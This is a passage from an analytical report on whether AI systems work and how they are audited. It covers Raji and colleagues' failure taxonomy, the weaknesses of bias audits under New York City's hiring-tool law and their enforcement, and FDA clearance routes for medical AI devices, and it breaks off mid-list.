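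*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for the general pattern in which an algorithm scores as fairer because it gets worse for the group it served best, without directly benefiting anyone else.

Giving up some accuracy to reduce a disparity can still be reasonable. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the EEOC, describes Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would quit. Evolv found that commuting distance was one of the best predictors, but dropped it because residential segregation ties distance to race. Many people would accept a slightly worse forecast for that reason, but they would need to know how much worse it became, which a harm audit doesn't measure.

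### The assumption that systems function

Many people audited AI for bias without first asking whether it worked. Raji and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this was because critics of AI shared its sellers' assumption that the products functioned. Someone who wants to remove the bias from a hiring tool usually expects the tool to still make useful predictions afterwards. Someone who wants the tool to explain its decisions, so that rejected applicants can do better next time, expects the score to mean something. Raji and colleagues cite a review of AI ethics guidelines which found that few acknowledged that a system might not work as advertised.

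To show how often the assumption failed, they used a crowdsourced repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology, and sorted them by cause into four groups.

| Family | What goes wrong | Example from Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data can't support the prediction | Software that claims to detect criminality from a face |
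| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or omit a safeguard | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records |
| Failures after deployment | Conditions or users differ from what developers expected | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | Sellers exaggerate or misdescribe what the product does | ScaleFactor's "AI" bookkeeping, which dozens of accountants mostly did by hand |

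The 283 cases can't be used to calculate how often AI systems fail. Raji and colleagues selected them because the technology had failed, from a list of incidents that had attracted attention, and nobody knows how many other systems were working properly at the time. The cases do show that the failures had many different causes and that some ruined people's lives. The most debatable category is "impossible tasks", because whether a task is impossible can depend on contested philosophical views, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge.

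The paper also reflects the state of AI in 2022. It cites language models that mishandled misspellings and the word "not", and it calls the fear of losing control of AI "extremely premature". Today's general-purpose models perform many tasks well, so it would be equally careless to presume that an AI product works or that it doesn't.

Whether a model works now depends on the particular use. A current model can probably summarise an applicant's interview accurately and judge whether she answered the questions. It is much less clear whether it can predict how good she will be at the job in a year, because the interview may not contain the necessary information. Better models reduce some of the engineering failures, but they can't recover information that nobody collected or stop salespeople from exaggerating. They may even strengthen the old assumption that these systems work, because a recruiter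 who has watched a model do many tasks impressively has little reason to suspect that it is guessing at another.

### The net-benefit argument

Raji and colleagues conclude that even a small harm is too much when a product doesn't work, because there are no benefits to weigh against it. A regulator who knows only that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.82 therefore can't tell whether the remaining disparity is acceptable. It might be tolerable if the tool brings in 34 more good employees, but not if its scores are random.

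This argument is incomplete, because a tool with no validity can still be useful to its owner. Random scoring reduces 1,000 applicants to 200 in seconds and saves recruiters weeks of work. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, suggests that employers buy unproven tools because they "simply don't care" whether the tools work. Ordinary interviews don't predict performance very well either, so an employer may lose little by switching, and it cuts its costs and gains a legal defence.

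But an open lottery would save just as much time, and the company wouldn't have to pay a vendor or make applicants answer six questions on video. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) recommend considering partial lotteries, which draw at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard, for scarce opportunities such as college admissions and research grants. They argue that this is more honest when nobody can predict success accurately, though they doubt that it suits decisions such as bail. The net-benefit argument works better with the lottery as the baseline, because a hiring tool's claim to predict performance is unsupported unless it picks better people than a lottery would.

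The tool can also do harm even when its ratio is 1. Narayanan thinks it demeans applicants to make them perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work on it. This mostly happens to people who apply for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely to the psychologists and engineers who build the tools. An audit of a single tool can't detect that inequality, because the engineers never apply through it.

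### "Buyers already have a reason to test"

Even if function matters this much, that doesn't mean a regulator should test it. The economic case for leaving it to buyers is that a company with useless hiring software ends up with worse staff, so it has a reason to check what it buys. Unless the law intervenes, the same company may lose nothing from an impact ratio of 0.60. By this argument, a regulator with limited money should spend it on the problem the market won't fix. Barocas and Selbst made a related point when they told the EEOC that bad models cause employers to overlook good people, so even an employer that cares only about profit gains by correcting the models.

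But only some of a tool's errors harm its buyer. The call-centre company notices the bad employees it hires. It never meets the 190 good applicants its tool turned away, and it has little reason to wonder about them as long as it can fill its vacancies. Those applicants bear most of the harm from the tool's mistakes. Self-interest gives the company a reason to care about positive predictive value, but much less reason to care about sensitivity.

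The gap can be larger when the buyer is a government. After the BBC exposed cheating in English exams that international students took for British visas, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sent someone else to sit the exam. Raji and colleagues recount that ETS classified 58% of 58,459 UK tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results and didn't seek an expert opinion before it began cancelling visas. Experts later disagreed about whether the error rate was closer to 1% or 30%. Some 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only a fraction of those won by disproving the accusation. The Home Office had the opportunity to test the software, but it was the students who stood to lose from its mistakes.

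Similarly, when a hospital's software misses a patient's illness, the patient suffers the consequences, though the hospital may face a lawsuit. Contract law doesn't fix this either. Raji and colleagues point out that a breach of warranty entitles the purchaser to roughly the value of the sale, and a rejected applicant or wrongly accused student hasn't purchased anything.

Buyers may also be unable to test the systems they buy. Barocas and Selbst note that employers often use packaged software and lack the access they would need to improve it. The economic argument is strongest where the buyer bears the consequences of nearly all the errors, as when a warehouse uses AI to forecast its own stock. It is weaker in hiring, policing and medicine, where many of the consequences fall on other people.

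### "Ground truth is too costly, and nobody agrees on it"

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without ground truth. Kim and Eisler stress in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that an auditor can measure a disparity even if the model is a complete black box. But a function audit may take years. Wang and colleagues give the example of loans, where a lender has to wait to see who defaults.

Waiting doesn't always produce a trustworthy answer, either. Job performance is hard to measure. A salesperson who closes many deals may be rude to customers and unbearable to colleagues, and students' ratings of their teachers are known to be biased. In criminal justice, arrests are used to measure crime, although the police arrest some groups more readily than others. Treatment can distort the record too. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of readmission for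 patients with asthma. Their risk was lower because hospitals were more likely to send them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A validation study based on those records would have confirmed the model's mistake.

A compulsory function audit could even give a biased tool official approval. If supervisors underrate women, software trained on their ratings will learn to underrate women too. An auditor who then checks the software's scores against the same supervisors' ratings will find that it predicts them well. Barocas and Selbst warned the EEOC that software biased in this way performs well on standard validity tests.

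These difficulties are real, but they weaken the vendor's claim as much as they weaken the audit. A vendor that sells a score as a prediction of job performance has already decided what performance means. According to Wang and colleagues, the outcomes HireVue's models predict include sales for sales representatives, one-year retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. If these measures are good enough to train and sell the software, they are good enough for an outsider to examine, and otherwise the vendor has no basis for its claim.

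Published results for HireVue also include AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good performer above a randomly chosen poor one. Guessing gives 0.5, and HireVue's models scored between 0.68 and 0.81 across industries. (The tool with a correlation of 0.3 would score about 0.64.) The researchers who reported these results wrote that anything above 0.60 suggests a model can tell the two classes apart "fairly well", but Wang and colleagues object that nothing supports this threshold. So there is evidence about whether such tools work, but in 2025 Narayanan knew of no vendor that had allowed an independent audit of their validity.

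Some function tests are useful even when the outcome measure is imperfect. An auditor can check reliability, for example, without knowing who is good at the job. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns ideas from validity theory into questions a team can ask about whether the predictive task is legitimate and the data suitable. An auditor can ask such questions about the supervisors' ratings before any long study begins, and might discover that the ratings are biased.

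The choice of which outcome to predict can itself cause harm. Wang and colleagues discuss ImpactPro, software from the health company Optum that helped decide which patients to enrol in a programme for people at high medical risk. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, which was a poor measure of need because less is spent on people with poor access to healthcare than on equally sick people with good access. To find that problem, an auditor would have to ask about the software's function, specifically what the prediction was for.

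### "A general-purpose model has no stated job"

A regulator could ask a chatbot's developer to show that the model won't help someone make a weapon, whatever the user's purpose. There is no comparable test of whether the model works, because users want thousands of different things from it, such as translating a letter, writing a poem or fixing a spreadsheet. Any test a regulator chose would quickly go out of date, and developers would train their models to pass it.

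This is a good reason not to demand a single function audit of the model, but it doesn't excuse an organisation that uses the model for a specific task. When the call-centre company asks a chatbot to rank applicants, the system has a purpose, and someone can compare the rankings with what happens later. The company may have written the instructions itself, so the model's developer couldn't test that use even in principle. Responsibility for the function audit should therefore move to whoever chooses the use, or to the vendor who packages the model for it. Red-teamers can still test the underlying model separately for dangerous outputs, although even they have to check whether making the model safer has made it refuse harmless requests.

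### "Testing would delay useful products"

Critics of efficacy rules for drugs have long complained that patients suffer while they wait for proof. AI products have the added problem that developers replace them quickly. If a company has to follow its recruits for a year, the vendor may have stopped selling the tested version before the results arrive. Large vendors can afford repeated studies more easily than small ones. The alternative to the software is usually a manager whose judgement nobody has tested, so regulators who demand proof only for the software may keep a better method from replacing a worse one.

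The comparison with the manager is the best part of this argument. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that governments rarely test whether their own written rules achieve their purpose. But the comparison is also a reason to run a function audit, because nobody can know which method is better without comparing them. Delay deprives the public of a benefit only if the new tool is an improvement, and otherwise it spares people the tool's mistakes.

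Regulators also don't have to require the same evidence for every system. Wang and colleagues would demand more from governments than from private firms, more where people can't go elsewhere, and more from systems that impose burdens, such as detention, than from those that offer opportunities. They see little wrong with a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends them advertisements. An employer testing a hiring tool could keep its existing process while collecting the tool's scores, then compare them with job performance. This would take time and money, but applicants wouldn't lose jobs because of an untested tool during the test. Frequent updates would remain a problem, because the vendor would need some evidence that the old results still apply to the new version, and a change of model would sometimes mean starting again.

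### "Proof that it works can legitimise a bad use"

Civil-liberties advocates have their own reason to be wary of function audits. Narayanan asks whether, if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would be just to jail people before trial because a computer predicted they would offend. One might still object that the state is punishing people for things they haven't done, or that defendants can't understand and challenge the score. If a regulator certified that COMPAS was accurate, courts could cite the certificate and treat those objections as settled.

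However, a harm audit can also make a bad use of AI look respectable. Narayanan observes that vendors of hiring software got considerable publicity from their bias audits while avoiding any scrutiny of validity. If this danger is a reason to object to certificates, it applies to both kinds of audit. The remedy is to require that a system pass a function audit, without treating a pass as permission to use it. Wang and colleagues take this view. Legitimacy may require much more, but they say a decision-making system must at least achieve its stated goals of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, because the public accepted such systems on the basis of those claims.

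Their paper is the most systematic attempt to show that a whole class of systems falls short. By "predictive optimization" they mean using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and making decisions about those individuals on that basis. COMPAS fits the definition. Software that forecasts where crimes will happen doesn't, because it makes no decision about a particular person. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they collected 47 possible examples and chose eight for close study, based on how serious the decisions were, how widely the systems had spread and how much documentation existed. They then checked each one for seven flaws:

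1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave a college because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't stop her.
2. The outcome in the data may differ from the one that matters, as with arrests and crimes.
3. The people in the training data may differ from the people the system judges. Some places that used a pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data, so its risk thresholds led to too much detention.
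4. Many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict.
5. The system may perform unequally across groups in ways that no adjustment to the algorithm can fix.
6. People may have no effective way to contest a decision.
7. People may change their behaviour to get a better score, for example by filling a CV with keywords from the job advert.

They found at least partial evidence for every flaw in every system, 56 combinations in all, but the strength of that evidence varies a lot. For COMPAS, they found concrete evidence of six flaws and partial evidence of the seventh. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, all seven entries were partial, which can mean that the evidence came from a similar system or from their own analysis. They attribute many of these gaps to companies' secrecy. Because they also picked the cases and judged the evidence themselves, the results show that the flaws recur in prominent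 systems but are weaker evidence that a new system must have them.

From this they conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to answer 27 questions before using one. At present, critics usually have to prove that each system is harmful. Five of the seven flaws concern whether the system does what its developer promises. The other two are unequal performance and the lack of a way to contest decisions. So the case against these systems also depends on evidence about whether they work, which critics have to collect if regulators don't.

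### Discrimination law needs evidence of function too

Even someone who cares only about discrimination will often need to know whether a tool is valid, because a disparity alone doesn't decide a disparate-impact case under Title VII. Raji and colleagues are right about this, but they write that the law requires a tool to be adequately predictive before anyone asks whether it is too discriminatory, when under Title VII the question of disparity comes first.

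In *Ernst v. City of Chicago* (2016), 98% of men and 60% of women passed the city's hiring test, an impact ratio of about 0.61. The trial court accepted the city's defence of the test. According to Advocate Magazine's *Disparate-impact claims in employment and housing*, the appeals court examined the validation evidence in detail under the Uniform Guidelines, reversed the decision and ruled for the women. Both courts had the same pass rates but disagreed about whether the city had shown that the test was valid.

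Validity evidence can also help the employer. Barocas and Selbst argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that machine learning fits the job-relatedness defence well, because its purpose is to find patterns that predict an outcome. Unless a worker can show that the pattern is spurious, Title VII "would appear to bless its use", even if the pattern reflects past prejudice. In their EEOC testimony, they distinguish models that are "not good enough", which a strict validity test might catch, from models that are "too good". For example, in a segregated city, a model that uses commuting distance may discriminate precisely because it predicts accurately.

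The best argument for some kind of separation is probably that a strong validity study could hide a large disparity if a regulator combined harm and function in a single grade. That is a reason to publish the two results side by side, but not to leave out the function audit. Without that audit, the regulator gives workers no help against models that work too poorly, and no way to tell them apart from models that work too well.

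Kim and Eisler are more optimistic about existing law, which they think suits algorithms better than it suits human managers. A worker's expert can rerun a model without a feature linked to race and measure the difference, which nobody can do with a manager's decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applications, a federal court described the company's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy", which helped the plaintiffs bring a nationwide claim. And a company that can't explain its model will struggle to prove that the model is job-related.

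In their view, few workers bring such cases because they don't know which algorithm rejected them and can't see how it treated everyone else. They propose sending fictional applicants through the software, making employers report outcomes by group, and giving regulators access to overall results. These measures would make disparities much easier to prove. They would help less with the last step of a Title VII case, where someone has to measure whether the worker's proposed alternative predicts performance as well as the employer's tool. Fictional applicants provide no data for that comparison because they never do the job.

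## Reviews of New York City's hiring-tool bias audits and their enforcement

Local Law 144 makes employers publish their bias audits, which two groups of researchers have collected. A third group interviewed people who carry out the audits, and the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, examined how the city enforces the law. The researchers and the Comptroller found few audits, large gaps in the data behind them and very little enforcement. They couldn't find out whether any of the tools picks better workers, because the law requires audits to report who got through the screening but not how anyone performed in the job.

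### Looking for the audits

In late 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits the way a job seeker might. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) gave them a random sample of 391 employers, drawn mostly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students had up to 30 minutes to search each employer's website, LinkedIn page and Indeed page. The study found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City.

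A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for one:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but keeps it private to avoid legal trouble.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
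- It has published the documents somewhere that nobody can find.

Some employers that haven't published a bias audit are violating New York City's law, while others don't need an audit, and an outsider can't tell which are which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had published an audit, but they couldn't calculate what share of employers had complied, because nobody knows how many needed one.

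Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some other employers had also backed away from them.

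The largest collection of audit reports is in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Six researchers, two of them from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), spent hundreds of hours compiling it. They searched careers pages, job adverts, privacy policies and auditors' websites, compared their list with other researchers' lists, and used each audit they found to look for more by the same auditor. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports, which contained 116 audits, counting each tool separately for each job it was used for.

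They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They compared this with an industry estimate that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. But a company can use such software without letting a score decide who advances, so the share that needed an audit may be far below 98%. Among the companies that needed one, the share with an audit is therefore above 2%, but it can't be calculated from the documents.

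The collection was also hard to preserve. Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the old web address, replacing the previous one. One report disappeared before the team saved a proper copy. The team found only 13 successors from 2024 for the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

### The published impact ratios

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8 (elsewhere they report that 96% were above 0.8, which would leave about 15 below it). In the larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These results can be consistent because one audit can contain many ratios. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and all 14 combinations has 23. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such audits would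 contain at least one that did.

All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from sex alone. In 41% of the result sets with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths that of white applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern. Low ratios occur by chance more often in small groups, so some of these results may be noise.

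The published ratios may also be better than the unpublished ones. Wright and colleagues calculate that a fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost an employer much more. A company with a bad audit might therefore risk the fine rather than publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, though it may have stopped using the tool.

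### Missing applicants

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. In several, far more applicants had missing information than complete information. The auditor leaves applicants with missing information out of the ratios and only has to report how many there were.

Suppose the call-centre tool passes 200 of 500 men and 180 of 500 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. Suppose also that all 100 were women. If the tool rejected them all, it passed 180 of 600 women, or 30%, and the true ratio is 0.75. If it passed them all, it passed 280 of 600 women, or 47%, and the women's rate divided by the men's is 1.17.

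Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case that can't be true of every group at once, because the same missing people can't all be Black and all be Asian. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, 50 of the missing applicants would then be women, and the ratio could fall only to 0.82. Both percentages show how many of the reassuring ratios depend on people the auditor left out, and neither is an estimate of how many tools have an adverse impact.

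Employers could easily narrow this range. The call-centre company knows which of those 100 applicants its tool passed, even though it doesn't know their sex. If 40 passed, the ratio would be 0.92 even if all 100 were women. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the pass rate for people with missing information, which Local Law 144 doesn't require.

### Data from somewhere else

About 75% of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't tell which the other 9% used. Some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator instead of taking them from the tool. The ratios would have been the same whether the tool was excellent, useless or badly biased. As the earlier example showed, random scores tend to produce good impact ratios in a large sample. In a 2024 audit of an image-analysis tool from HackerRank, which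 sells coding tests, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Even an audit that uses real hiring records may include records from other employers. The airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools, and some of the numbers in them were identical. Gerchick and colleagues think the matching numbers probably came from the same analyses. The law allows employers to pool their data, but readers often can't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

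The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits, and nobody can judge whether a score predicts good performance without knowing what the job is.

Auditors differed even in how they interpreted the formula for the impact ratio. The law defines it as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1. Most of those audits came from DCI Consulting Group, which combined results in a way that sometimes compared groups with one that was not the highest-scoring.

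### Auditors' accounts of the work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors they interviewed liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked well. One called it "the first pancake", meaning that a first attempt always comes out badly but makes later ones possible.

The auditors' main practical problem was getting data. The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records and may be unwilling to share them. Non-disclosure agreements sometimes hindered access as well. Once auditors had the data, the city gave them little guidance on which records to use. One auditor said that anyone doing an audit in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules forbid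 it. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

Some of the auditors also told the researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. This supports the suspicion that employers hide bad results. But the evidence is the recollection of a few anonymous people who sell audits and benefit if buyers believe biased tools are common.

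The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some did the calculations, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on fixing problems or certified other people's audits. Some employers had another department in the company do their early audits. Two interviewees pointed out that US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but others thought that working closely with a client led to a better audit.

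Some of the expertise needed for validity studies was already available, since at least one auditor had a background in occupational psychology, the field that developed such studies for hiring tests. But clients often began by asking whether even the required audit was worth the money, so probably few would have paid for a validity study as well.

### Enforcement up to 2025

The city gave the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection no new resources for enforcing the law. Mayuga, who led the department at the time, told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Mayuga described an "education-first approach" and said the department had not received many complaints.

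Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about these tools from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 audit of that period suggests one reason for the low number. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, to complain about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. A better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them or that the employer should have published an audit.

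The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department decided whether the companies had broken the law without using its formal workbook for such reviews or the help available from the city's technology office.

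The 17 are only potential violations, since nobody has fully investigated them. The larger problem is that all 32 companies came from lists of published audits that the Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled, so the review couldn't find an employer that used a tool and published nothing. Outside researchers can't settle those cases, but a regulator can demand documents or a demonstration of the software. The Comptroller found that the law allowed the department to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, but that the department rarely did so.

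The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Because the department has largely not looked for violations, the lack of evidence is weak support for its view that most employers comply.

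### Changes in 2026

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and worker protection. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) says that the city's AI strategy, which Levine outlined in the autumn, emphasises enforcing existing laws.

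These changes make tougher enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, and WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But in August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still said that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department implemented the Comptroller's recommendations.

Perfect enforcement would greatly improve coverage, because every employer that needed an audit would publish one. Investigators would also catch invented data, but they still wouldn't check whether the tool predicted job performance.

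### The Comptroller's reviews of government AI

The Comptroller asked broader questions about the government's own AI. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) describes a review of four New York State bodies, responsible for prisons, motor vehicles, transportation and services for older people. State agencies' uses of AI included monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent applications for driving licences. According to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*, published by BABL AI, which itself sells audits, the Comptroller found that none of the agencies had regularly audited its systems for accuracy, bias or reliability.

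Accuracy and reliability concern whether a system works, and in the state review the Comptroller treated their absence as a failure of oversight. The Comptroller probably approached hiring tools differently because the task was different. In the hiring review, the Comptroller was checking whether a city department enforced a particular law, which requires only a harm audit. In the state review, the Comptroller could ask what responsible use of AI would involve. Officials who check a law's enforcement have little reason to examine whether systems work if legislators left that out of the law.

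In 2026 the Comptroller also followed up on a 2023 review of AI in New York City's own agencies. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that by April the city had only partly carried out the review's recommendations. It had no complete list of the AI tools its agencies used, no consistent standards and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Risk assessments were partly voluntary. These gaps are more basic than a lack of accuracy tests, because the city can't test a tool it doesn't know an agency is using. A planned Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to analyse agencies' tools and evaluate their risks. It was due by June, but by late summer City Hall had announced little beyond six budgeted positions.

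### Audits as publicity

Vendors of hiring software used audits to reassure customers before New York City required any. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA and decided for itself what the evaluation would cover. In 2021, researchers from Northeastern University and employees of pymetrics jointly published an audit of pymetrics' software, which scores applicants on how they play computer games. The audit checked whether the code enforced the four-fifths rule, as the company had promised. Narayanan's complaint about bias audits as publicity fits this pattern.

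Local Law 144 gave vendors more material for advertising. It doesn't require them to publish their audits, but some do. Gerchick and colleagues found one vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. An audit of software from Beamery used only test data and marked every result green, for "clear". The auditor BABL AI declared that a tool from Eightfold had passed various standards, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit by BABL AI in which a tool had failed anything.

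Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) warned in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that claims of this kind are hard to verify because auditing has few shared standards. Readers can use the published documents to identify an exaggerated claim about bias, but the documents usually contain nothing they could use to check a claim about performance.

Most proposals for better audits would not add a test of whether scores predict job performance. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, none of which is such a test. They include a public register, permanent copies, coverage of age and disability, fuller access for auditors, and ratios at the cut-offs that employers actually use. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam and colleagues, who conduct audits under the law, propose adding checks on how a company manages the risk of bias. *What we learned while automating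 bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells software for these audits, also focuses on the data and the measures of bias.

Some of these changes would still help someone study a tool's validity. A better bias audit could include the tool's version, the job and the employer's cut-off, all of which a validity study needs. The study would also need data on how the people hired performed in the job. Those data are in the employer's personnel files, which Local Law 144 gives an auditor no right to see.

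## Reviews of medical AI clearance files and forensic software validation reports

Developers usually have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that medical AI works before selling it in the United States, and forensic laboratories have to test DNA software themselves before using it in criminal cases. Unlike New York City's hiring law, both regimes therefore address whether the system works. But the FDA clears most AI devices without evidence that patients do better, and a laboratory can arguably comply with a national standard for DNA software without defining acceptable performance.

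### The FDA's three routes to market

US law makes the FDA responsible for providing reasonable assurance that medical devices are safe and effective. Software generally counts as a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat disease. A device can reach the market in three main ways:

- **510(k)**, which takes its name from a section of the law. The developer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. If the technology differs, the developer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.
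- **De Novo**, for new kinds of device that pose a low to moderate risk and have no predicate. Once the FDA has accepted one, later devices can use it as their predicate.
- **Premarket approval**, for high-risk devices. The developer has to provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, which makes this the route most like the approval of a new drug.

In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized*, Alshahrani (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) went through the 510(k) pathway, 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The FDA authorised a record 335 in 2025, up from 235 the year before. New versions of a product can appear as separate entries, so Alshahrani estimates that the list contains about 1,195 different devices.

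One De Novo decision can lead to the clearance of many later products. Twenty-two of the 40 decisions created categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 devices through 510(k). Alshahrani also cites earlier research that traced many AI devices, predicate by predicate, back to devices without AI. The developer of the latest device in such a chain has shown that it compares well with an accepted one, but perhaps no one in the chain ever tested whether patients benefited.

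### How a tool can be cleared on stored images

Suppose a company has built software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It could get clearance like this:

1. The company states what the tool is for, which is to alert radiologists to X-rays that may show a collapsed lung so that they read those first.
2. It picks a predicate, perhaps an older alert tool for the same condition.
3. It collects 300 stored X-rays from a few hospitals. Radiologists who can't see the software's output decide that 100 of them show a collapsed lung, and their verdict serves as the ground truth.
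4. The software finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 20 of the other 200.
5. The company submits these results and a comparison with the predicate. If the FDA agrees that the tool has the same purpose and performs as well, it clears the tool.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 510(k) clearance doesn't require prospective testing on people, in which patients are followed from the moment the tool is in use. A tool can therefore be cleared without any doctor having used it to treat a patient.

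Tests on stored images can also give a misleading idea of how often the tool's alerts will be right in practice. In the test, 90 of its 110 alerts were right, a positive predictive value of 82%, but a third of the test X-rays showed a collapsed lung. If only 1 in 100 did in a real hospital, the tool could read X-rays just as well and still raise 990 false alarms among 10,000 X-rays while finding 90 of the 100 collapsed lungs. Only one alert in twelve would be right, because far more of the X-rays would show healthy lungs.

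Even if only one alert in twelve is right, the tool might be worthwhile if that alert gets a patient treated sooner. But the radiologist might have reached that X-ray ten minutes later anyway, and the false alarms might have delayed someone with a different emergency. A hospital would have to compare patients with and without the tool to find out. Clearance can rest on correct predictions on a test set (the third of the five meanings of "it works"), without evidence of the better outcomes that patients care about (the fifth).

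Clearance doesn't establish that competing products agree. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that measures plaque in the arteries of the heart, makes this point about tools that doctors may soon use to choose treatments. If two cleared products measure the same patient differently, the treatment could depend on which one the hospital bought.

### Software that needs no clearance

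Some software escapes even this review. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. Software qualifies for the exemption if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as CT scans or heart traces.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
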